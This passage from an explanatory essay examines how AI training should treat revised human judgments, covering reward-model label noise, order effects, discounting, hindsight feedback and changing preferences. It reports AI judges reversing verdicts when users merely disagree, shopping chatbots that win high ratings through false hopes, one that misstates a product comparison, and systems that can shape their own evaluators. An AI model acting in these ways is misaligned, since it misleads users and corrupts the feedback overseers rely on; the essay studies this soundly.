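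Another version described the model's choice correctly, but added that the user thought the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then switched in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error affected the other two. The user offered no argument or new fact, so there is little reason to call these changes corrections. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and newer judges may behave differently. The experiment still shows that a developer can't assume an AI judge's second answer is more considered just because it came later.

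### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu trained two Bradley-Terry reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on about 160,000 comparisons and reversed some of the labels at random to test the effect of wrong labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of training labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

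The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. If raters prefer A to B with probability P and a fraction s of labels is reversed at random, the training data will show A winning with probability

P′ = (1 − s)P + s(1 − P)

Suppose A beats B in 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. Randomly reversing 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 68% and nearly halves the gap, to 0.75, but A still has the higher score. With enough data, random reversals preserve the order as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. They still weaken training, because a smaller reward gap moves the policy less from its starting point.

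Errors concentrated on particular pairs can do more damage. Wu also reversed the 30% of labels on pairs with the largest score gaps and, separately, the 30% on pairs with the smallest. The smaller reward model then disagreed with one trained on clean labels on 23% of test pairs when the largest-gap labels were reversed, and on 40% when the smallest-gap labels were. When every label on the close pairs is reversed, the labels there are consistently wrong, so averaging can't correct the error.

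Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of choosing from more responses disappeared when half the labels were wrong, because such labels contain no information. But the corrupted model's scores kept rising with the number of responses, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think that selection was improving the responses.

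These experiments show how wrong labels would affect a reward model. They don't show that 91%, or even 16%, of human labels are wrong, because the choice-blindness experiment didn't measure how many of the original choices were errors.

### Reflection and the order of the questions

If reflection corrects judgments, it should reduce the influence of factors people consider irrelevant, such as the order of two questions. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this by comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, who ought to be good at reflection, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

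The participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

Participants gave diverting the boxcar an average rating of 3.2 when they saw that case first, but 4.2 when they had already judged another case. When the switch case came first, 24% rated switching and pushing equally, compared with 45% when the push case came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

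Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the first case as the others did (98 seconds versus 49), but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. The study was large enough to have a very good chance of detecting even a small reduction in this effect.

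Reflection changed people's judgments. Among those who had to wait, 39% rated the two cases in their pair equally, compared with 54% of the rest. But the order of the cases affected their answers as much as it affected everyone else's. A developer who slowed raters down and saw their judgments shift could easily mistake the shift for an improvement.

Wording had a similar effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between two programmes for saving people from a disaster, one whose outcome was certain and one that was risky. When the question described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when it described the same outcomes by how many would be saved. Philosophers who claimed expertise in such effects showed no sign of being less affected, nor did those who said they already had a stable opinion. But the expert groups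 were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Some of these effects may be more reasonable than they look. People could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", which makes the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should apply equally to the second question a person sees, but preferences on that question moved closer to an even split.

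The evidence for order effects is also weaker for general principles than for particular cases. The doctrine of double effect says that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the researchers' 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw the cases in one order accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order. The later study found no such effect among philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the effects on particular cases.

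A wish to be consistent may cause part of the order effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel obliged to judge the switch more harshly, much as the developer gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades. Each person's answers are then consistent with each other, but they depend on which question came first.

### Telling a correction from a new answer

A revised answer can count as a correction if it can be checked against something other than itself. The repealed workplace policy provides such a fact. A rule that someone adopted in advance is a weaker check, because it can show that some choice in a set needs to change without showing which one. An overlooked sentence in a job advert falls between the two, because the sentence is certainly there but people may disagree about how unfair it is.

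Most of the other changes lack comparable support. Students who explored more possible answers ended up with fuller instructions, and developers who graded more outputs changed their criteria. The instructions and criteria may have improved, but the studies had no independent test of this. The trolley experiment did have such a test, and it found no improvement from waiting and thinking. When AI judges switched because a user disagreed, the user had given no reason.

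To test whether reconsidering removes an order effect, researchers could show the push case first to half of a group and the switch case first to the other half. They could then explain the order effect to everyone and let them revise both ratings. If the two halves ended up with the same average ratings, reconsidering would have removed the effect, although both halves could still be wrong for some other reason. If each half's ratings stayed close to where they began, the revised judgments would still depend on which case came first, even if people sincerely endorsed them.

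## How can a learning algorithm combine an earlier and a later judgment?

An algorithm can count both judgments equally, keep only the later one, give older judgments less weight, weight each by its estimated reliability, or store both with the circumstances in which they were made. The best choice depends on why the rater's answer changed, which can't be determined from the two answers alone. Most of these methods need more data than a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

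### Five ways to combine two answers

Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B on Monday, sees the same pair again on Friday, and prefers B.

| Method | What happens to the two answers | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count both equally | A and B get one vote each | Both answers are equally good evidence of one lasting preference |
| Keep only the latest | The vote for A disappears | Monday's answer adds nothing to Friday's |
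| Discount by age | The vote for A counts for less | Preferences drift, so older answers are weaker evidence of today's |
| Weight by reliability | The answer less likely to be wrong counts for more | The developer can estimate each answer's error rate |
| Store both with their circumstances | Both votes stay, with dates, wording and reasons | Somebody will be able to interpret them later |

Reward models usually give every answer equal weight. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. They worried that raters' criteria might shift over time, so they included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary in most batches. The share of raters who preferred one kind stayed roughly constant. This is evidence against a shift in the group's standards, but individual raters' standards could still have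 shifted in opposite directions.

A standard Bradley-Terry fit turns one vote each way into a tie. If d is A's lead over B in score, and σ is the same function as before, the two votes contribute

log σ(d) + log σ(−d)

to the log-likelihood. The total is −1.39 when d is 0 and −1.63 when either response leads by 1. It is highest at 0, where each response has a 50% chance of winning. Swapping the dates changes nothing. A rater who is indifferent, one who misclicked on Monday and one who changed her mind on Thursday all produce the same tie.

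However, the two votes don't cancel out if other comparisons have already given A a lead. Adding one vote each way shrinks that lead, whereas deleting both votes would leave it unchanged.

### Weighting answers by reliability

Suppose the rater has a fixed preference, and that A and B are equally likely to be the preferred response before we see any answers. The rater was in a hurry on Monday, with an error rate of 0.3, and took more care on Friday, with an error rate of 0.1. If the errors are independent, there are two ways to record A and then B:

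- The rater truly prefers B, so Monday's answer is wrong and Friday's is right, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
- The rater truly prefers A, so Monday's answer is right and Friday's is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

The probability that the rater truly prefers B is therefore 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. If the error rates were equal, it would be 50%, which matches the Bradley-Terry tie. If the rater had been careful on Monday and hurried on Friday, the 79% would apply to A. So when the preference is fixed, a later answer is better evidence only if it is more reliable.

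With more answers, the same calculation gives each one a weight of log((1 − e)/e), where e is its error rate. A careful answer here has a weight of 2.20 and a hurried one 0.85, so one careful answer outweighs two hurried ones but not three. These weights are correct only if the errors are independent.

A developer could train the reward model to give B a 79% chance of winning, instead of treating B as the certain winner. B's score would then be 1.35 higher, the same gap as if 79% of raters preferred B.

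### When the preference may have changed

Let q be the probability that the rater's true preference switched between Monday and Friday. With the same error rates and q = 0.2, the probability that the rater now prefers B rises from 79% to 85%. Even if both answers have an error rate of 0.1, that probability is 76%, because only Friday's answer would reflect a switch.

The difficulty is estimating q. Suppose a developer asks many raters about a pair twice and finds that 18% of answers reverse, equally often in each direction. At least three explanations fit:

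| Error rate | Probability of a real change | Predicted reversal rate | Probability that someone who answered A, then B, now prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 18% | 50% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 18% | 76% |
| 0% | 18% | 18% | 100% |

These explanations predict the same frequency for every possible pair of answers, so asking more raters twice wouldn't distinguish between them. The developer needs several answers from each rater before and after the suspected change, as in the true-and-error model.

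Even a longer series of judgments may leave it unclear why a person's answers changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruited 1,410 people for a larger version of the kidney study described earlier, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. About 6% to 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice, depending on the scenario. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Among the 196 people with the steadier answers, these models tended to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on.

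These people may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely settle such questions and that researchers should also collect people's reasons. They recommend giving recent answers more weight when people have really changed their minds, and using training methods that tolerate wrong labels when the errors are random.

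They also found that AI models predicted the least stable participants' choices poorly. A neural Bradley-Terry model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and unstable session models than for people who were stable on both measures. Inconsistent answers are hard to predict whatever the cause, so this gap doesn't show that their preferences changed. A better sign of change is that errors for the least stable group grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Constant random error wouldn't produce that trend, but increasing tiredness could.

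### Discounting older answers

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation to preferences that drift. They begin with a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which scores depend on time:

P(A beats B at time t) = σ(r_A(t) − r_B(t))

The aim is to estimate the scores at the present time, T. Recent comparisons may be scarce, so the method uses old ones too but gives them less weight. It maximises

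L = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

where t is the time of each comparison and γ is a number between 0 and 1. As in ordinary direct preference optimisation, a response's score depends on how much more likely the trained policy is to write it than the starting policy was. With γ at 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight about every 13.5 time steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary direct preference optimisation.

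If each step is a day, Monday's vote for A has 81% of the weight of Friday's vote for B, and the fit gives B a 55% chance of winning. If the votes were 40 days apart, B's chance would be 89%. With one vote each way, the size of B's lead depends entirely on the dates, so the method is only as accurate as its assumption about how fast preferences drift.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small language model, with simulated drift:

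- In one test, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted current preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary direct preference optimisation.
- In other tests, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain date and another supplied them afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, discounting was up to 20 points more accurate.
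- When preferences didn't drift, the two methods performed about equally well.

Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. In a separate simulation without a language model, a sliding window, which ignores comparisons older than a cut-off, learned more slowly than discounting but eventually did about as well if the window was the right length. It did worse when the window was long enough to include outdated preferences.

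These results show that discounting can track a shift once it has happened, but they don't show that human preferences shift in this way. In the tests that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the researchers chose γ using the true date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. A wrong γ might not matter much, since accuracy in the simulation without a language model stayed above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

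The theory also suggests that allowing for drift requires much more data. The guaranteed limit on the policy's loss shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, whereas standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Discounting also reduces the weight of a careful answer from last year by the same amount whether the rater still agrees with it or has changed her mind.

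Later methods adjust to change in other ways. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) varies the weights across the turns of a single conversation so that outdated context counts for less. *PREFER* (2026) updates its estimate of what a user wants from review summaries after each round of feedback. When the researchers gradually moved a simulated user's interest from one aspect of a product to another, the estimates followed with a lag. A version that chose material partly at random recovered better, probably because it was less likely to show the user only what they had liked before.

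*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current reward from recent comparisons in its prompt, without retraining. The researchers prove that choices alone may not be enough to identify the reward in this setting. They also prove that adding response times can solve this problem, but a pipeline that saves only the winner doesn't keep them.

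### Rating advice after its consequences

A later judgment may deserve more weight because the rater has seen what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary RLHF, a customer rates the conversation before finding out whether the product is any good, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it can't convince the customer that a television has a feature it lacks.

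During training, Llama 3.1 70B played the customers, predicted the outcomes and supplied the preferences. The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked a required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

With immediate feedback, a chatbot built on Llama 2 7B earned an average simulated rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating fell to 0.41 but the utility rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own smaller model predicted the outcomes, utility was still 0.12, so the predictions didn't have to be very accurate.

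Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots built on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product:

| Measure | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
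| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, even though one gave much worse advice. The buyer gave the hindsight rating after learning a relevant fact, so it should have a lower error rate and deserves more weight here. If developers had averaged the two ratings, they would have given the less informative first rating equal weight.

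The experiment is a favourable case for hindsight because the buyer finds out at once whether a television has 8K resolution. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulated outcome is only as accurate as the model that predicts it. Another limitation is that the training preferences came from an AI model. They matched the majority choice of human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but ten shopping scenarios are a small sample.

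Customers judging in hindsight also can't account for alternatives they never learn about. In one case, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got the required feature and had no reason to complain. Giving evaluators information about every option during training would address this problem, but real customers rarely have that information.

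### Checks that flag a contradiction

Some methods ask raters to reconsider when their answers don't fit together. Saiko (2009), in *Specific Characteristics of Applying the Paired Comparison Method*, describes a widely used check that the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed for expert judgments. An expert states how many times more important one item is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. The judgments form a table of ratios. If they are perfectly consistent, the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, equals the number of items, h. Contradictions make it larger. The consistency ratio is

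CR = [(λ − h)/(h − 1)] / RI

where RI is a reference value for random judgments, which Saiko approximates as 1.98(h − 2)/h. If the ratio exceeds 0.1, the expert should revise the judgments.

If an expert says that A is three times as important as B, and B three times as important as C, consistency requires A to be nine times as important as C. If the expert says three times instead, the consistency ratio is 0.103, just over the limit, even though the order is transitive. If the expert says that A is twice as important as B, B twice as important as C, and C twice as important as A, the judgments form a cycle and the ratio is 0.38. The ratio therefore measures contradictions in strength as well as in order, like the cyclic part of HodgeRank.

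In a long list, a serious mistake may hardly affect the consistency ratio. Saiko found that reversing one judgment among 20 to 30 items could change the consistency index, the ratio's numerator, by only 7% while changing an item's final weight by 30%. He therefore proposed checking each answer as the expert gives it. His program examines every set of three items that the new answer completes, and prompts the expert to correct an answer if the three answers conflict. When three experts weighed 28 items, their estimates agreed more closely when the program checked their answers.

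Closer agreement doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. The program also flags an expert who judges A equal to B and B equal to C, but A more important than C. Those answers are reasonable if the differences between neighbouring items are too small to notice, as they were for the renter comparing flats.

Saiko's program also favours earlier answers over later ones, because once it has checked the comparisons involving the first two items, it treats only the newest answer as possibly wrong. Suppose an expert's true ranking is A, then B, then C, but an earlier slip recorded C over A without triggering a warning. When the expert later correctly chooses B over C, the program finds a cycle and flags that choice. Changing it to C over B removes the cycle but leaves two wrong answers instead of one.

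If the software requires a correction after every cycle, even a rater who answers by flipping a coin will end up with a record that has no cycles. The record will look perfectly consistent, even though it contains no information about anyone's preferences. Saiko warns that automatic corrections made without the expert may also destroy meaningful data.

### Talking a judgment through

A conversation can give raters more room to explain a contradiction than a warning on a screen. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that develops a personal reward model in this way:

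1. The user names a value, such as respect, and comments on a varied set of examples of an AI agent's behaviour.
2. A language model guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others to consider.
3. The user responds, and can go back and revise the earlier comments.
4. The system asks about the example it is least certain how to judge.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour.

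The user's earlier and later statements both remain in the conversation, so the language model can take into account what changed and why. A Bradley-Terry fit would use only the number of times the user preferred each option.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. After a reflective dialogue, each person labelled 50 new examples. The personal reward models reached 68% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. A similar system that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue reached 59%, as did small neural networks each trained on 30 labels from one person. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, probably because people had different ideas of respect.

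In the other study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The reflective system scored 65%, compared with 53% without the dialogue. Individual neural networks trained on 30 labels scored 79%, but the reflective system used only six examples from each person, so it may be most useful when labels are scarce.

Revision can't explain most of the improvement, because only 7 of the 21 people in the apple study and 1 of the 9 in the car study revised their comments. For the rest, the conversation may simply have given the language model more information. The test may also have favoured the reflective system, because participants labelled the examples after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. The system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had influenced them.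 Blair and colleagues could test this by collecting labels before the conversation and again some weeks later.

### Keeping feedback open to reinterpretation

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposes that a system should never treat its interpretation of feedback as final. If it discovers that a rater has been taking "helpful" to mean "informative", it should be able to reinterpret all of that rater's earlier answers. Its method of detecting misunderstandings may also be wrong, so people should be able to correct that method, the way the system learns from their corrections, and so on at every level. People can comment on only a few levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others.

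Demski calls this learning normativity and compares it to learning a language. Children learn correct usage from adults who make mistakes and can't state all the rules, yet they don't treat every mistake as correct. A system that learned preferences the same way might recognise a contradictory answer as an error without a perfect record to compare it with.

Demski also sketches an algorithm in which the system repeatedly selects its own goals and learning rules. To limit the damage from a mistaken goal, the system picks at random from the better options rather than always taking the one that seems best. He acknowledges that the sketch falls short of his aim, because the effect of each piece of feedback is fixed once the system has processed it. The algorithm would also need an enormous amount of computation. Critics doubt that people can give good feedback at the higher levels, since they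 often miss considerations in the abstract that would be obvious in a concrete case.

### What a training pipeline would have to record

Developers can adopt a modest version of Demski's idea by keeping the original answers and refitting the reward model when they learn more about what those answers meant. The necessary data depend on the method:

| Method | Extra data to record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
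| Count both equally | None | Real changes look like ties |
| Keep only the latest | Rater, pair and date | Useful earlier answers are lost |
| Discount by age | Date | Training runs to choose the discount rate |
| Weight by reliability | Rater, session, working conditions and blind repeats | Extra labels to estimate error rates |
| Store both with their circumstances | All of the above, plus wording, order, instructions and reasons | More of each rater's time |
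| Hindsight feedback | Both ratings and the outcome that the rater saw | A delay, or a model to simulate outcomes |
| Consistency checks | The original answer, the warning and the final answer | Interruptions |
| Reflective dialogue | The whole conversation | 16 to 18 minutes per person, and a language model to make every judgment |

Dates and rater codes are easy to store, and the blind repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would only slightly increase the number of labels. Reasons take more work because raters have to write them and somebody has to interpret them. Linking one person's answers over months also creates a detailed record of that person's values, which the developer has to protect.

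The pipeline should also record whether the rater could see the earlier answer. Without this record, a developer can't tell a blind repeat from a revision, and may count deliberate changes of mind as errors when estimating the error rate. If a tool prompts a correction, the developer should save the new answer alongside the old one, because developers who later want to discount, reweight or ignore the correction will need both.

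## When should a later judgment replace an earlier one?

A later judgment can deserve priority for two reasons. It may be better evidence of what the person wanted all along, or the person may now have the authority to decide, whatever they wanted before. Philosophers and economists largely agree on which judgment to follow when someone has learned a relevant fact, but they disagree when the person's values have changed, especially if a system trained to please them caused the change.

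### Evidence and authority

A man with a peanut allergy orders a curry, learns that it contains peanuts, and switches to soup. Both before and after he learned this, he wanted a meal that wouldn't make him ill, so the second order is better evidence of what he wanted. A woman books a walking holiday in January and cancels it in June because she has lost interest in walking. The booking correctly reflected what she wanted in January, but the cancellation should replace it because the holiday is hers.

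If a later judgment counts only as evidence, its date doesn't matter in itself, and a careful early answer can outweigh a hurried late one, as the reliability weights in the previous section imply. If the later judgment counts because of authority, it can replace the earlier one even when the person has thought about it less than before. The two grounds also call for different treatment of old data. A developer should correct the man's first order because it misrepresented his wishes from the start, while the woman's booking is still a true record of January, though it no longer applies.

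Paid raters have little authority to change which answers count as good by changing their own preferences. They usually compare answers to a question someone else asked, and the developer wants their judgments as evidence of what users would find helpful. If a rater stops liking long answers, long answers don't become any worse for users. Someone instructing their own assistant has more of this authority, because the assistant's work is for them.

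### Savage's reversal

The best-known case of a person overruling his own choice is that of the statistician Leonard Savage. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts how the economist Maurice Allais put two questions to Savage over lunch at a Paris conference in 1952. The first was a choice between Gamble 1, which paid $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2, which gave a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was a choice between Gamble 3, an 11% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4, a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do.

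Those choices contradicted his own theory, in which a rational person maximises expected utility. Let u be the value of $500,000 to him, v the value of $2,500,000, and 0 the value of winning nothing. Choosing Gamble 1 implies that u > 0.1v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.1v. Choosing Gamble 4 implies that 0.1v > 0.11u, so no values of u and v are consistent with both choices.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, explains how he resolved the conflict. He imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets that would produce all four gambles:

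| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks within a pair, so he ignored them. On the remaining eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure money, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote, "I have corrected an error," although he still felt drawn to his original answer.

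Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

It is hard to say what Savage's error was. He had understood the prizes and probabilities correctly at lunch, and Dietrich and colleagues find no faulty step in his thinking. He later looked at the same gambles in another way and trusted the preference he had then. He could also have restored consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1. The error is just as hard to identify in the radio example, where the man may be too careless about $93.85 when he is spending thousands, or too careful about it when he is spending nothing else.

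Other people don't reliably revise their answers as Savage did. In the Slovic and Tversky experiment, which Dietrich and colleagues describe, 29 people answered Allais's questions. Those whose answers matched Savage's initial ones then read his argument for changing them, attributed to a "Dr S". The others read an argument for Savage's initial answers, attributed to a "Dr A". Most people in both groups kept their answers, and Dr A persuaded slightly more people than Dr S did. The sample was too small to show which argument is more persuasive, but the result doesn't support the idea that everyone would make Savage's correction if somebody explained it to them.

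I think Savage's reversal is good evidence of what he wanted, because he adopted the new view of the problem himself and stood by it. It is much weaker evidence of what anyone else who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 wants.

### What makes a later judgment better or worse

Savage also gave a general argument for informed judgments. Suppose somebody receives free information before making a choice. They can ignore it and choose as they would have without it, so they can't expect to do worse by having it. He allowed one kind of exception, in which the information itself does harm. For example, a sick man may live fairly cheerfully while dying soon is only a possibility, but lose that cheerfulness if he learns it is certain.

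The argument assumes that the person's values stay the same and that they use the information well. Under those conditions, it supports preferring the judgment someone makes after trying a product or discovering a false claim. Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly treat revised choices as closer to what people want to express, because people made them with more information. But the researchers do not conclude that breaking a rule such as transitivity is definitely a mistake.

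A later judgment can also be worse because of fatigue, hunger or the hindsight bias described earlier. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. With the delivery time held constant, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon than just after lunch, though they were no better informed in the afternoon.

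*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which choosing an option led people to value it more and the rejected option less, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. People also persist with failing projects because they have already invested in them. A rater may therefore stand by an old label partly because they gave it.

Other people's opinions can have the same effect. A teenager who says she no longer likes a band after her friends laugh at it may have changed her taste, or may just want to avoid being teased. Asking her again in front of the same friends won't show which.

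Adaptation to bad circumstances is a harder case because the change can be sincere and lasting. A woman whose family won't let her study may stop wanting to. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. If we always trusted the later judgment, her family could remove her complaint by keeping her at home long enough. But not every adaptation is suspect. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming has no reason to treat the old preference as the real one.

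### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many behavioural economists hope to avoid choosing between earlier and later judgments by recovering the preference underlying a person's inconsistent choices. Critics call this preference purification. In Thaler and Sunstein's version, a person's true preferences are those they would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

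This works well when there is an independent standard. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy identical electricity at a needlessly high price have made a mistake, since they presumably want to pay less. The mistake is much harder to find in an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug were willing to sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of only $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to more than double its value, but we can't tell from this whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low.

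Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no reason to believe that this inner chooser exists. They imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent in the cafeteria, and then give him flawless reasoning and self-control without changing his feelings. Joe now knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he can choose the more prominent item without making an error, and there is no hidden preference for an economist to find.

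Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of purification. Hausman replied that purification needs no inner chooser. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets every binge, her own concerns and beliefs show that she would be better off choosing fruit. In their rejoinder, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. He regards preferences as evidence of a person's welfare only when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted, and he doesn't think they constitute welfare.

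A defender could also define a person's true preferences as the ones they would have after the smallest change that makes their attitudes consistent. This definition doesn't require an inner chooser, but it often gives several answers. The renter from the first section could become consistent by reversing any one of her three choices, and each flat comes first in one of the resulting rankings. Dietrich and colleagues make the same objection to economists who treat a cycle as proof of error.

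*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts approaches by how they infer what is good for people from what they choose. Some rely on consumer sovereignty, while others require a person's welfare judgments to be independent of context. Joe's case shows why the choice of approach matters. Respecting what he picks means accepting that the display determines his choice, while ignoring the display means deciding for him.

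Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must decide for a patient may need a consistent model of the patient's wishes, and can build one without claiming that the patient's wishes were consistent all along. A Bradley-Terry reward model makes sense in the same way, as a useful simplification of inconsistent judgments.

### When neither self is mistaken

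So far, the later judgment has mostly been a possible correction to the earlier one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which there may be nothing to correct. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

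Suppose Derek works in an office, and the assistant can either leave him there for ten years or keep him writing poetry for ten years. At first he is ambitious, and gives each year of poetry 10 points and each year at the office 0. After a year of writing, he gives each year of poetry −10, and the office still gets 0. He knew from the start that he might be unhappy, and he hasn't discovered that he was wrong about any fact, so his scores changed because he now cares about different things.

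In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks whether a desire still gives someone a reason to act after they have lost it. Some desires are conditional on lasting. A person who wants to swim this afternoon usually wants to only if they still feel like it then. Derek, by contrast, wanted to be a poet whatever he later came to feel, and he now hates writing. If all of a person's desires count equally regardless of date, his lost ambition still gives him a reason to become a poet. Many people find that hard to believe, which supports giving authority to the later self.

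But the assistant's decision determines which later self there will be. Krister Bykvist discusses this problem in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), using the example of someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. He argues that whether you should lead a life depends on how you would feel about it while living it, not on how you would feel about it if you never led it. On that view, ambitious Derek's enthusiasm doesn't count when judging the years when he would be a poet. We still have to compare the poet's misery with the office worker's frustration, even though the two have different standards.

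In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of past, present and future selves in a weighted average. In a simplified version, let w be the weight on ambitious Derek, who gives ten years of poetry 100 points, and 1 − w the weight on the poet, who gives them −100. The total is

100w − 100(1 − w) = 200w − 100

Ten years at the office score 0, so poetry scores higher if w is more than one half. Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is right for everyone. The formula makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it, because the two Dereks will probably disagree about w as well.

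L. A. Paul would question the numbers. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, both teach people something they couldn't have learned in advance and change what they care about. If writing is like that, Derek can't know beforehand how bad the poet's life will be for him. The poet has better evidence, but he also has new values, so his judgment doesn't show what ambitious Derek would have wanted had he known. The two grounds for trusting a later judgment are then hard to separate.

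### When the system can change the judge

Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that can choose which later self will judge them. Their formal setting, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, extends the standard model of reinforcement learning. It contains:

- s, the situation in the world
- θ, the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a, the system's action
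- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state θ assigns to an action and its result
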